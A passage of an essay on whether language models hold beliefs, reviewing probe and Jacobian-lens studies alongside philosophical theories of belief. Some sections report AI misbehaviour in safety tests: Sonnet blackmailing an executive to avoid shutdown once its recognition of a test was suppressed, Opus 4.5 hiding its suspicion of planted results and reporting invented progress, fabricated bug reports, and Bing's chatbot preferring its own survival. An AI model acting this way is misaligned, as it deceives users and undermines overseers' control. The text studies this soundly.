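Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine vision-language models 1,000 questions each about photographs, such as how many of an object a photograph contained. Then they replaced every photograph with a black rectangle. In all nine models, a linear probe on the activations distinguished black pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy. But one model made up an answer about the missing picture 1.1% of the time, and another did so 99.4% of the time.

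The probe is weak evidence that the second model believed the picture was blank and pretended otherwise, because the probe's task was so easy. A black rectangle looks unlike any photograph, and in eight of the nine models the probe was over 99% accurate from the first layer, before the model had done much with the picture. A photograph of a street also takes up much more disk space than a black rectangle of the same dimensions, so a program could pass this test by checking only file sizes, and nobody would say it believed the picture was blank. In the logic study, by contrast, probes were close to chance in the early layers and became accurate only in the middle ones, so the model had to work something out first.

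Hong and Quan conclude only that the activations contain information that the picture is missing, and leave open whether the model uses it. They took two further measurements to see whether the information reached the output.

The first was how much more likely sentences such as "The image is completely black" became when the picture was black. They required the average log-probability per token to rise by more than 1.5, which makes each token about 4.5 times as likely. The second was how far the black picture shifted the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities:

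shift = sum of p · ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's probability with the photograph and q is its probability with the black rectangle. If "two" falls from 80% to 50% and "three" rises from 20% to 50%, the shift is 0.8 · ln(1.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.4) ≈ 0.19. They averaged this over the tokens with the largest shifts and required more than 1. The 9,000 cases came out like this:

| With a black picture | Share of cases |
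|---|---|
| Sentences about a blank picture hardly became more likely | 5.6% |
| They became more likely, but the answer's probabilities hardly moved | 18.6% |
| Both changed, and the model still described or counted things in the picture | 28.1% |
| Both changed, and the model declined to answer or said that the picture was blank | 47.8% |

Only the second row fits the idea of information that is present but unused, and only imperfectly. The black picture barely affected the answer, but it made the model more likely to say that the picture was black, so some part of the computation used it. In the third row, the picture clearly affected the output, and the model made something up anyway.

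Hong and Quan call the third row "visual sycophancy", though no user was pressuring the models. They suggest "visual akrasia" as an equally good name, after the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgement. Either name assumes that the model had a judgement to act against, which is what we wanted to find out. The size of the group also depends on the threshold they chose. It would be 35.8% of cases if they required a shift of 0.5 and 14.7% if they required a shift of 2.

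The Qwen3-VL models declined to answer or pointed out the blank picture in 93 to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B made up an answer in 72%. The probe was almost perfect on all of them, so we can't use its accuracy to determine which models believe that the picture is missing.

An invented answer might also have more than one source. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied models that answered questions about pictures they had never received. They suggest that a model sometimes relies on the wording of the question, and at other times may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. Their evidence is indirect, and they left the causal test to later work. Probes were much better at identifying answers that probably didn't depend on the picture when the questions were about radiology, where the wording gives few clues, than when the wording gave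 more. If models do sometimes represent a missing picture, one probe might read "blank" and another "two dogs" from the same model at the same moment, and we would need a reason to call one of them the model's belief.

This explanation is the least like blindsight. D.B. guessed correctly because information about the X and the O influenced his guesses. Information that affected nothing would be more like the activity in an eye whose optic nerve has been cut. The eye still responds to light for a while, and a scientist could measure the response, but the person could not use it to guess what was in front of them.

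The models in the third row are not much like D.B. either. He denied seeing anything, whereas they were asked questions such as how many dogs were in the picture. A person could invent an answer to that question and still say, if asked, that the picture was black. Researchers could check whether this is true of the models by asking, after every invented answer, whether the picture was blank. If a model answered yes, it had the information available for report all along.

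### Words that a model is disposed to say

To test whether a piece of information affects some outputs and not others, researchers need a way to change that piece alone. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed such a tool at Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens turns an activation into a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

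Take the activation h_ℓ after layer ℓ at one token. If we increase one of its numbers slightly, the numbers in the last layer change too, both at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here t is the position of the token whose activation changes, and t′ is the same position or any later one. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates what it would contribute to the last layer in a typical text. The model's own final step then turns the result into a probability for every token:

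lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In this formula, "norm" rescales the numbers, W_U holds the weights the model uses to score tokens, and "softmax" is the model's usual way of turning scores into probabilities.

The lens averages over texts to separate what an activation is about from what the model does with it in one text. For example, a direction might stand for spiders. In a text containing the question "How many legs does a spider have?", strengthening that direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 and the score for "8" by 3. In two other texts, it raises the score for "spider" by 3 and by 1 and does not change the score for "8". On average it adds 2 to "spider" and 1 to "8", so the lens ranks "spider" first.

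This method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The researchers swap two words by measuring how much of each word's direction an activation contains and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the lens listed it in the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the matching answer in 70% of 50 such questions.

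The lens sometimes lists things that a model never mentions. In a safety test, a tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its research teams. Opus left the results out of its reply and reported invented research progress. At one point in the search results, the lens listed "fake", "fraud", "poison" and "injection" (as in "prompt injection", which means planting text to manipulate a model). So Opus probably treated the results as a trick without telling the user. Because the lens lists only words, someone still has to work out what "fake" refers to.

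### Reporting French and writing Spanish

Gurnee and colleagues used a swap to find out which tasks depend on the J-space. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and four kinds of task. In one example the passage was in Spanish, and they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for the question that came with it:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
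|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after someone has inserted a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

When asked for the word for "hello", the model changed its answer from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and when asked for the currency before the euro, it changed from the peseta to the franc. The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so an observer could decode it in all of them, but only some of the answers depended on it.

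A model that identifies a passage as French while continuing it in Spanish only loosely resembles a patient who denies seeing a movement but still points the right way. When G.Y. has to guess, his guess follows the stimulus, but the edited model's guesses about authors and currencies followed the false information, as its report did. If forced to choose between Spanish and French, it would presumably have chosen French.

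The model also had to answer a question to say that the passage changed language, and the swap did not affect that answer, so the split is not neatly between saying and doing. Gurnee and colleagues describe the difference as one between flexible and automatic processing. They admit that they can't predict which of the two a new task will need, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as whatever the model can still do without the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition, so testing it would require an independent way to decide which tasks are automatic.

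The researchers ran a similar experiment on line length. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. While Sonnet did this, the lens listed almost no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens, and Sonnet answered 46, or 65 with the swap. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

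Here the model uses information about line lengths that is missing from the J-space, but when someone asks for it, the model brings it into the J-space and reports it correctly. This is only partly like blindsight, because asking G.Y. whether he sees something doesn't help him see it. The line lengths are more like the feeling of your shoes, which you can describe as soon as someone mentions it.

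### Avoiding a word

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe a test modelled on the exclusion task, in which G.Y. had to name the place where a patch had *not* appeared.

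Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which points to France without naming it. It then had to name the country, or else name a different one. The researchers deleted the direction for "France" either in the earlier layers of the J-space's working range or in later ones:

| | Asked to name the country | Asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted in earlier layers | Named it about as well as before | Failed to avoid it about five times as often |
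| Deleted in later layers | Named it less often | Also said it less often |

The results in the row for the earlier layers are the closest match to blindsight in these experiments, at least on the orthodox reading. Claude still had enough information about France to say "France", but could no longer use it to say something else. G.Y. likewise often chose the location he was supposed to avoid. In both cases, the information biases the answer towards the stimulus, but the system cannot use it freely.

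Critics of the human experiment could reply that deleting a direction may weaken the information about France without removing it. The model might still be able to name the country, since the croissants and the tower suggest it anyway, but the remaining signal might be too weak for it to recognise France as the thing to avoid. Phillips similarly attributed G.Y.'s result to a weak signal and a strict cut-off.

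The late deletions are weak evidence that naming isn't simply the easier task, because they made naming worse without making avoidance worse. However, the late layers mostly prepare the next word, so deleting "France" there makes the model less likely to say it whatever the instruction. That makes an instruction not to say it easier to obey.

It would also help to know how often Claude failed before the deletion. Dehaene and Naccache report only that failures increased fivefold, which could mean a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. The larger rise would show that early deletion had nearly destroyed the ability.

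### Does the J-space carry a separate stream of information?

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, tried to repeat some of the experiments on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and reported mixed results in the same set of commentaries. Swapping words had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Telling it to think about something had some effect on the lens, and tests across languages worked. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed. He thinks this may be because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. He doesn't list the language swap or the avoidance test among his replications.

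One of Nanda's failures affects how to interpret the spider and ant example. On factual questions with a hidden step, such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step. The direction for "France" may already contain some of the direction for "Paris", in which case replacing France with China would change the answer without any reasoning from country to capital. Nanda doesn't think this explains the results on Claude, where swapping the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. He suspects the questions were too easy for Qwen to need a separate step.

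Nanda was also cautious about a test in which Sonnet could blackmail an executive to avoid being switched off. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses in which Sonnet wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. This could mean that Sonnet had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But the deletion also makes the words harder to write, and writing "this is a test" affects everything the model writes next. Nanda still expects a real effect in the same direction, because Sonnet never attempted blackmail before the deletion, even when it hadn't mentioned a test.

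Critics have also objected to the name "J-space", which sounds like a separate compartment. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in each activation, and combinations of the token directions can produce any activation. Similarly, you can reach any point on a flat map by combining sixteen compass directions. If you can use only one direction at a time, you can reach only the points on sixteen lines from the centre, which are still part of the same map. The J-space is the set of activations you can reach by combining up to about 25 token directions at a time.

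The language swap doesn't establish that Claude keeps separate stores of information for reports and for writing. Claude may continue in Spanish because it represents Spanish in a form that doesn't line up with the word "Spanish", or because the passage, whose activations the researchers left alone, contains plenty of other evidence of the language. Such explanations are hard to rule out. Swapping number words, for example, often failed, and Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may do small sums outside the J-space or represent small numbers in a way that their directions don't capture.

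The experiments show that some directions matter much more for reports than others. The researchers split Claude's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 or 7% of the variation, and a part outside it. Then they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped one part at a time. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the other part did so 5% of the time, and never when they kept the J-space part fixed. The way they built the lens did not guarantee this result, because the other part could also have affected the report.

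Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept in their commentary that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single stream, with shared machinery deciding what enters and what happens next. The lens picks out directions with a large average effect on what the model says, so it might collect many directions that are otherwise unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues did find some evidence of shared machinery. When they disabled a small group of components that copy J-space information between tokens, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Butlin and his colleagues find this suggestive but not conclusive, since these components might carry only fragments of the J-space.

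The comparison with blindsight requires only that information guide one kind of response and not another, which is a weaker condition than a single stream. The language swap provides half of the evidence for this, because it changed the language Claude reported but not the language in which it continued the passage. The other half would be an edit that made Claude continue the passage in French while still telling the questioner that the passage was in Spanish.

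## Which signal counts as the model's belief

The stationery shop's model told the owner that printer paper had run out, but it then shipped twenty boxes, and a probe's output was "in stock". The model's answer conflicts with both its action and the probe's output. The philosophers who disagreed about Maria on the glass walkway would also disagree about what this model believes.

On the judgement view, the model believes what it sincerely endorses, as long as the endorsement fits a pattern of sensible reasoning. If the owner asks what to tell a customer who needs paper today and the model recommends another shop, it seems to believe that the paper is sold out, which makes the shipment a mistake. But if it answered "sold out" only because the owner had said she thought so, the answer isn't an endorsement, and the view doesn't yet settle what the model believes.

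On the action view, the model believes there is paper, provided it is trying to send goods that exist. A model that ships whatever a customer requests would have acted the same way if the warehouse were empty. This view also has the same problem it had with Maria's bet, because answering is an action too.

On the in-between view, the question of whether the model believes there is paper may have no yes-or-no answer. Someone who assumed that it does would predict the order correctly and the reply wrongly, and the opposite assumption would reverse those results.

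The alief view seems to suit the example best, but it leaves open which signal is the belief. The model could believe the paper is gone and ship it out of habit. But text written by shops also habitually apologises for empty shelves, so the reply could be the automatic response and the order the considered one. Gendler could treat speech as the considered side because Maria goes on calling the glass safe however long she reflects. Nobody has shown that a model's answers are considered in this sense. The probe doesn't settle the question either, because an alief also has content, and "in stock" could be the content of the alief or of the belief.

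### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a model's internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded values are mostly right about matters on which the model should know the truth. A researcher could give the shop's model the stock list and check the probe on 200 products. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, but it is hard to say which false beliefs are reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet. They also want the beliefs to help explain why the model succeeds at its tasks. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one assumes she is right about whether it is raining but not necessarily about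 monetary policy.

This limits the test to settled facts, where other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth. In the shop, "is in stock" coincides with "is on the stock list". To separate the two, the researcher would have to include products whose listing is out of date, when the model has been told this.

Coherence means that the readings fit together. If "there is paper left" gets a high score, "the paper has run out" should get a low one, and the probe should also work on "there is paper left and the staples have run out". A researcher can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but coherent readings cannot give high scores to both "even" and "odd". Coherence alone is a weak condition, because a probe that tracked "most Westerners believe this" would also give fairly coherent readings.

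Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects, so a probe trained on stationery should also work on geography. A direction that stood for truth in sentences about cities but for falsehood in sentences about numbers would fail this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity because researchers most need to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer. They concede that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way, and that there is already weak evidence against a single truth direction in real models.

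Use means that the model relies on the representation as one would rely on a belief. In one of their illustrations, a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. A researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model now recommends a newspaper. For the shop, she could push "in stock" towards "sold out" and watch both outputs:

| Result of the edit | Likely explanation |
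|---|---|
| The model stops shipping and still answers "sold out" | The information guides orders, and the answer comes from something else |
| The model stops shipping and now answers "in stock" | The answer depends on the information but reverses it, as in a lie |
| Nothing changes | The model doesn't use this information, or uses another copy of it |

Only the last result is evidence against the probe's reading. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs also help a model that is trying to deceive, so a false answer doesn't show that the model lacks the true belief. The reversed answer wouldn't prove that the model was lying either, since one Qwen model distinguished valid from invalid conclusions well but assigned them the wrong letters.

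Another direction might stand for "sold out", control the answers and meet the conditions about as well. The model would then have two contradictory belief-like representations. Albahari drew the same conclusion about Fiona, who has the phobia of heights. Testing both directions outside the shop could decide between them, because the one that works on more subjects better meets the uniformity condition.

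### Information without belief, and belief without a look inside

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a state can carry information about the world, and even represent it, without being a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed, but the snow doesn't know anything. On their account, a belief differs from other representations because being false makes it defective. Believing that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't is defective in this way, but imagining it is not.

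They apply this to the stages of a model's training. At first, a model only has to predict text, so its internal states do their job if they help it predict, whether or not they are true. At this stage, even an accurate internal picture of the world would not consist of beliefs. If developers later reward the model for truthful answers, truth becomes a standard for its states, and they can become beliefs.

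On this account, whether the shop's model has a belief depends on how it was trained. Two models could have identical activations for "in stock", but only the one trained for truthfulness would have a belief, and an auditor could not detect the difference with any probe. The people who rate answers also reward pleasant ones, so it is unclear how much of the training has to aim at truth for the model to have a belief.

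Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat representations and dispositions to act as separate requirements for having a mind. They think models meet the first on all the main philosophical theories of representation. Their central example is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

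Beliefs and desires explain what someone does only if her actions consistently promote some goal, and a model's outputs may be too changeable for that. Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence from models playing strategic games suggestive, but in the version they published in 2026 they still call the data inconclusive. Similarly, the order for twenty boxes is evidence of a belief about paper only if the model has something like the goal of delivering what customers ordered, and one order can't establish that.

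Schwitzgebel removes the requirement about representations. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he compares beliefs to personality traits. Someone is an extravert because of how she tends to act, feel and think, whatever it is in her brain that causes those tendencies. He says the same about believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. He counts conscious experience among these dispositions, and nobody knows how to establish whether machines have it, so he introduces "belief*", which is belief without any commitment about consciousness.

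A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently gives that answer when asked directly.
- It often relies on the fact when other questions make it relevant.
- It rarely denies the fact, claims ignorance of it, or denies what obviously follows from it.
- It commonly draws conclusions from it together with its other beliefs*, or enters a state that makes it more likely to state them later.
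- All of this stays fairly stable unless the model gets new evidence.

The shop's model meets the condition about direct answers for "the paper has run out", but it fails the condition about relying on that claim elsewhere, because it orders the paper to be shipped. So it doesn't clearly have either belief*. The probe's reading matters only as evidence about what the model is likely to output in other situations.

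Schwitzgebel wrote that models generally fell short of these conditions. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded cobalt. He thought models did well enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, to count as having belief* about it. Developers have since replaced those models, so newer ones would need to be tested to see whether they are consistent about less familiar matters.

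### One number behind sixteen outputs

Smolin and Wilder provided such a measurement in September 2026, using the three domains described earlier, one of which was kidney disease screening. If a model holds a belief about whether a patient has kidney disease, one number between 0 and 1 should predict all of its responses about that patient. They assumed that the number, z, affects each yes-or-no decision in this way:

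log-odds of "yes" = α + β · log-odds of z

where β must be positive, so a stronger belief never makes "yes" less likely. They estimated α and β separately for each kind of request. Suppose that for the request "Should this patient be tested?" α is 2.77 and β is 2. If z is 0.2, the model recommends the test half the time. If z is 0.5, it does so 94% of the time, and if z is 0.1, 16% of the time. The belief at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no" is the model's cut-off for that decision, in this case 0.2.

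Three of the 16 requests asked how likely the disease was, and 13 asked for decisions. The researchers fitted the formulas on some of the cases. On new cases, they then predicted the decisions from the likelihood answers and the likelihood answers from the decisions. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the capable models, z accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the responses being predicted. Using two numbers for each belief, or more flexible formulas, did not detectably improve the predictions.

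The most capable models also remained predictable when the researchers fitted the formulas on two domains and tested them on the third. For these models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses over 90% as well as all the remaining responses together did. This supports asking a capable model what it thinks, at least when it has no reason to mislead.

Other requests described the same choice in different words. A model might be told to recommend a test if the chance of disease is above a third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet of one point to win two. All three imply a cut-off of one third for someone who cares only about the average result. The strongest models came close to the cut-off they were given, while weaker models often required a higher probability before betting. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model can still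 have one degree of belief but convert it into answers inconsistently.

A similar explanation might remove the conflict in the stationery shop. Suppose the model's degree of belief that paper is in stock is 0.6. It ships if that figure is above 0.3, because a late delivery does little harm, but tells the owner "in stock" only above 0.9, because she dislikes false promises. The probe's cut-off is 0.5. The model then ships but answers "sold out", and the probe outputs "in stock", although the model has only one belief. The owner could test this by giving the model a newly checked stock list that shows paper. If its answer changes to "in stock", different cut-offs probably caused the conflict. If it still answers "sold out", the conflict has another cause.

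Philosophers might still doubt that z is a belief. In an essay on the psychology of models, Wilder accepts that predictability isn't enough, since a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. He thinks the system should also behave roughly as a rational agent with the belief in question would. Without such a standard, one can explain any behaviour by supposing bizarre enough beliefs.

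It is also unclear whether a belief belongs to the trained model or to a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Responses that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict responses that followed another, but usually less well than they predicted responses that followed the same piece. The belief therefore belongs partly to the model and partly to the conversation. If the shop's model answered the owner in one conversation and issued the order in another, its belief about paper might have differed between them.

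### Can a model's reactions change while its statements stay the same?

An alief-like layer would be a set of reactions that could change without changing the model's stated beliefs. In Gendler's account, fifty crossings would lessen Maria's shudder without changing what she believes about the glass.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that bears on this question, though the researchers designed it to test Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In that model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes a person's immediate thoughts, what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. The researchers trained ten open models on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions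 written from a single core belief: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

They then gave the models a questionnaire, written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six replies to each, one for every belief. They took the model's choice to be the reply with the highest average log-probability per token. On five kinds of question that the training had not covered, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training, when the rate was the 17% expected by chance. For direct statements about the self, the shift was about 19 to 32 points, at least as large as the shifts in coping, memory and explanation. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift.

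The change also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Versions trained as "incapable" and "capable" got about the same number of factual questions right when they had to answer. When "I don't know" was an option, the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had answered correctly.

In these models, training on reactions changed statements too. The researchers also estimated a direction in the activations for each belief, using only the questions about immediate reactions. Adding the direction to a model without this training shifted its answers to the other questions. The largest shifts were 30 to 60% as large as those from training, which suggests that reactions and statements partly share a source.

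It is less clear that the shared source is a belief. When the researchers subtracted how likely each reply was after a neutral opening, the shift in one Llama model fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief. Much of the effect was therefore a general preference for certain replies. A person who thinks she is incapable should show it more at an exam than at a party, but the models didn't express a belief more strongly in the situations it was about. The "I don't know" answers are harder to explain as a general preference for certain replies. But Wu and colleagues did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence, which is one of the main tests for telling a belief from an alief.

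In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to change a model's behaviour by training what it says about its choices. They interrupted ten thousand of Claude Haiku 4.5's tasks at random points, added a question such as "What is the most honest thing to do now?", and trained the model to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles. They didn't train it on how to continue the tasks.

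Haiku behaved differently in the tests even though nobody asked it to reflect. In 27 test cases, the researchers put Haiku in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created one to report, then asked for a progress summary. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

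The researchers then used the Jacobian lens to find words that had become more active, such as "ethical" and "honest". Deleting the directions for those words raised the trained model's dishonesty score in the bug test back to 0.22 and left the untrained model's at 0.25, so the improvement seems to have depended on them. In the role-plays, the deletion raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the trained model's rise may be unrelated to the training.

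These experiments are evidence against a sealed layer, but they don't show that all of a model's signals change together. In Zhao's experiments, aligning two small models reduced their explicit bias but not their implicit bias. Gurnee and colleagues found an internal reaction that usually didn't change what the model said. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then began its reply for it by picking the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases Sonnet went on to argue for the rejected option. When they instead planted a factual error or gave a third person an implausible preference, it argued for the planted choice only 3% of the time.

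This looks like an objection that never appears in the model's output, though the finding doesn't show that any later step uses the signal. The case differs from Maria's shudder because the internal signal, unlike the model's current output, agrees with the preference the model stated earlier. The judgement view can handle this easily. Sonnet didn't choose the words that committed it to the option, so its arguments for that option are poor evidence of endorsement.

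### When the theory changes the verdict

Theories of belief mostly agree about what a model believes when its signals agree. If a model says Paris is the capital of France, plans journeys accordingly, and changes both its answer and its plans when someone edits one internal representation, the remaining disputes concern consciousness or training history and would rarely affect an audit. Schwitzgebel describes a nursing robot whose pills someone has secretly moved. The robot goes to the old drawer, tells others the pills are there, and asks who moved them when it finds the drawer empty. On almost any theory that allows robots to have beliefs, it falsely believed the pills were still in that drawer.

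They also agree on much of what to do next about the printer paper. An auditor with any of these views would want to rephrase the question, check whether orders depend on the stock list, and edit the representation that the probe reads. She shouldn't trust the answer or the order until she has done this.

Once the results are in, the choice of theory affects whether the auditor should call the model's answer a lie. Smolin and Wilder note that deceiving someone means misleading them knowingly, so a charge of deception needs a belief that the answer contradicts. Suppose the model consistently tells the owner that the paper is gone, while its orders follow the probe's reading. On the action view, the model believes there is paper, so its answer looks like deception and the developer should work on honesty. On the judgement view, the model told the owner what it believed and then shipped by mistake,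 so the developer should work on how it places orders. On the in-between view, the auditor should describe the pattern of answers and orders without using the word "lie".

The theories also differ on how much a probe can show on its own. Suppose a model drafts a company report, and a probe's output is "false" for one sentence that affects nothing else the model does. If the probe has met Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions on many other subjects, an auditor could reasonably treat the output as the model's belief, because the uniformity condition is meant to cover cases nobody has checked. Under belief*, the output is only a reason to look further. The auditor would have to ask the model about the sentence again in a different setting, or give it a task in which the claim matters, and see whether it abandons the claim.

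The judgement view and the action view can also disagree after a repair. Suppose the developer trains the shop's model to say "in stock", and it now says so consistently and gives sensible advice on that basis. Its answers now match its orders, because it had been shipping paper all along. If a later delivery really fails and the model says "sold out" but keeps shipping, an auditor who holds the judgement view would conclude that the model correctly believes the paper has run out, but that its orders don't reflect this belief. An auditor who holds the action view would conclude that the model still believes there is paper.

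## Where the human comparison breaks down

An auditor who asks whether the shop's model believes there is paper assumes that someone in particular gave the answer. With people, that assumption is nearly always safe. Maria may be wrong about her fear, or lie about it, but she is still the one speaking. The judgement view and the action view both depend on this assumption, because they compare what a believer says with what the same believer does.

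### Who is speaking

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that there is no speaker behind a chatbot's words as there is behind a person's. The developer puts a hidden text before the conversation that describes, say, a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as that character would. The conversation can then shift the model into another character. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them.

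They add that many characters fit the text so far and each new sentence rules some of them out, so the model doesn't choose one character at the start. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model "thinks of" an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, much as Shkolnikov's models named different secret options. On this account, the characters seem to have beliefs, but the underlying model has none.

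This weakens the comparison with implicit and explicit attitudes most. Sanne's reaction times and questionnaire answers come from the same person, so it makes sense to ask why they disagree. When researchers added one sentence telling models to answer as someone who uses Straattaal, the models' ratings reversed. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, neither set of ratings was the models' own.

But they were describing models before the further training that turns them into products, and they said it was unclear how well their account would apply afterwards. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) also objects that role-play normally requires someone to play the role; an actor playing Hamlet, for example, has his own opinions about ghosts. It proposes treating models instead as minimal cognitive agents, which can have beliefs to a greater or lesser degree. Smolin and Wilder found that one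 number predicted a capable model's answers to many kinds of request, which fits this view better than it fits a constantly changing cast of characters. The finding would also fit a single character that the model plays very consistently.

Even a steady character's reports can depend on things that should not matter. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four commercial models the impossible task of submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new complaint. With each action, the models also had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could use one other tool, which had no effect on the task. In some sessions, Szeider described this tool as resetting the model's processing to a neutral state and suggested using it when strain was high. In others, Szeider described it as just a status check.

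After a model used the "reset" tool, its strain rating fell by 1.17 points on average, although no model completed the task. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drop was 1.48 points after a reset and zero after the status check. The tool's description alone produced the effect, even when the tool returned a neutral message. Szeider then told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still gave lower ratings after a reset, while Opus stopped using the tool.

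The models chose when to use the tools, which complicates this result. If a model resets when its rating is unusually high, the rating will probably fall afterwards anyway. The status check controls for this only partly, because its description doesn't mention strain. Comparing ratings over whole sessions avoids this problem. Between the first ten actions and the late part of a session, Opus's average rating rose by 0.65 points with the reset tool available and by 1.60 with the status check. Gemini's rose by nearly the same amount in both cases, 0.62 and 0.75.

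Szeider points out that people also report less pain after taking a sugar pill, and we don't consider their reports false. The description may have changed something inside the model, making the lower rating accurate, or nothing may have changed and the model simply wrote a rating that fit the description. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. So sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself separate models from people, though it does make a model's rating a poor guide to how its task is going.

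### Explanations learned from other people

A model learns to talk about itself from text in which nearly everyone who writes "I" is a human with a body and a limited lifespan. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Bing's chatbot reportedly said it would probably choose its own survival over a user's.

The same point weakens the comparison with confabulation. Training text is full of people giving plausible reasons for what they did, and it almost certainly includes accounts of P.S. and the shovel, the stockings, and the switched photographs. If a model gives a neat but false reason for an answer, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1, it may be imitating the way people explain themselves.

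If models learned from people to invent reasons for their behaviour, the resemblance is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. If the habit had arisen separately in each, it would suggest that any system with limited access to its own workings tends to fill the gaps. Similarly, when two students make the same odd mistake in an exam, their teacher has much less reason to think the question is misleading if one copied from the other.

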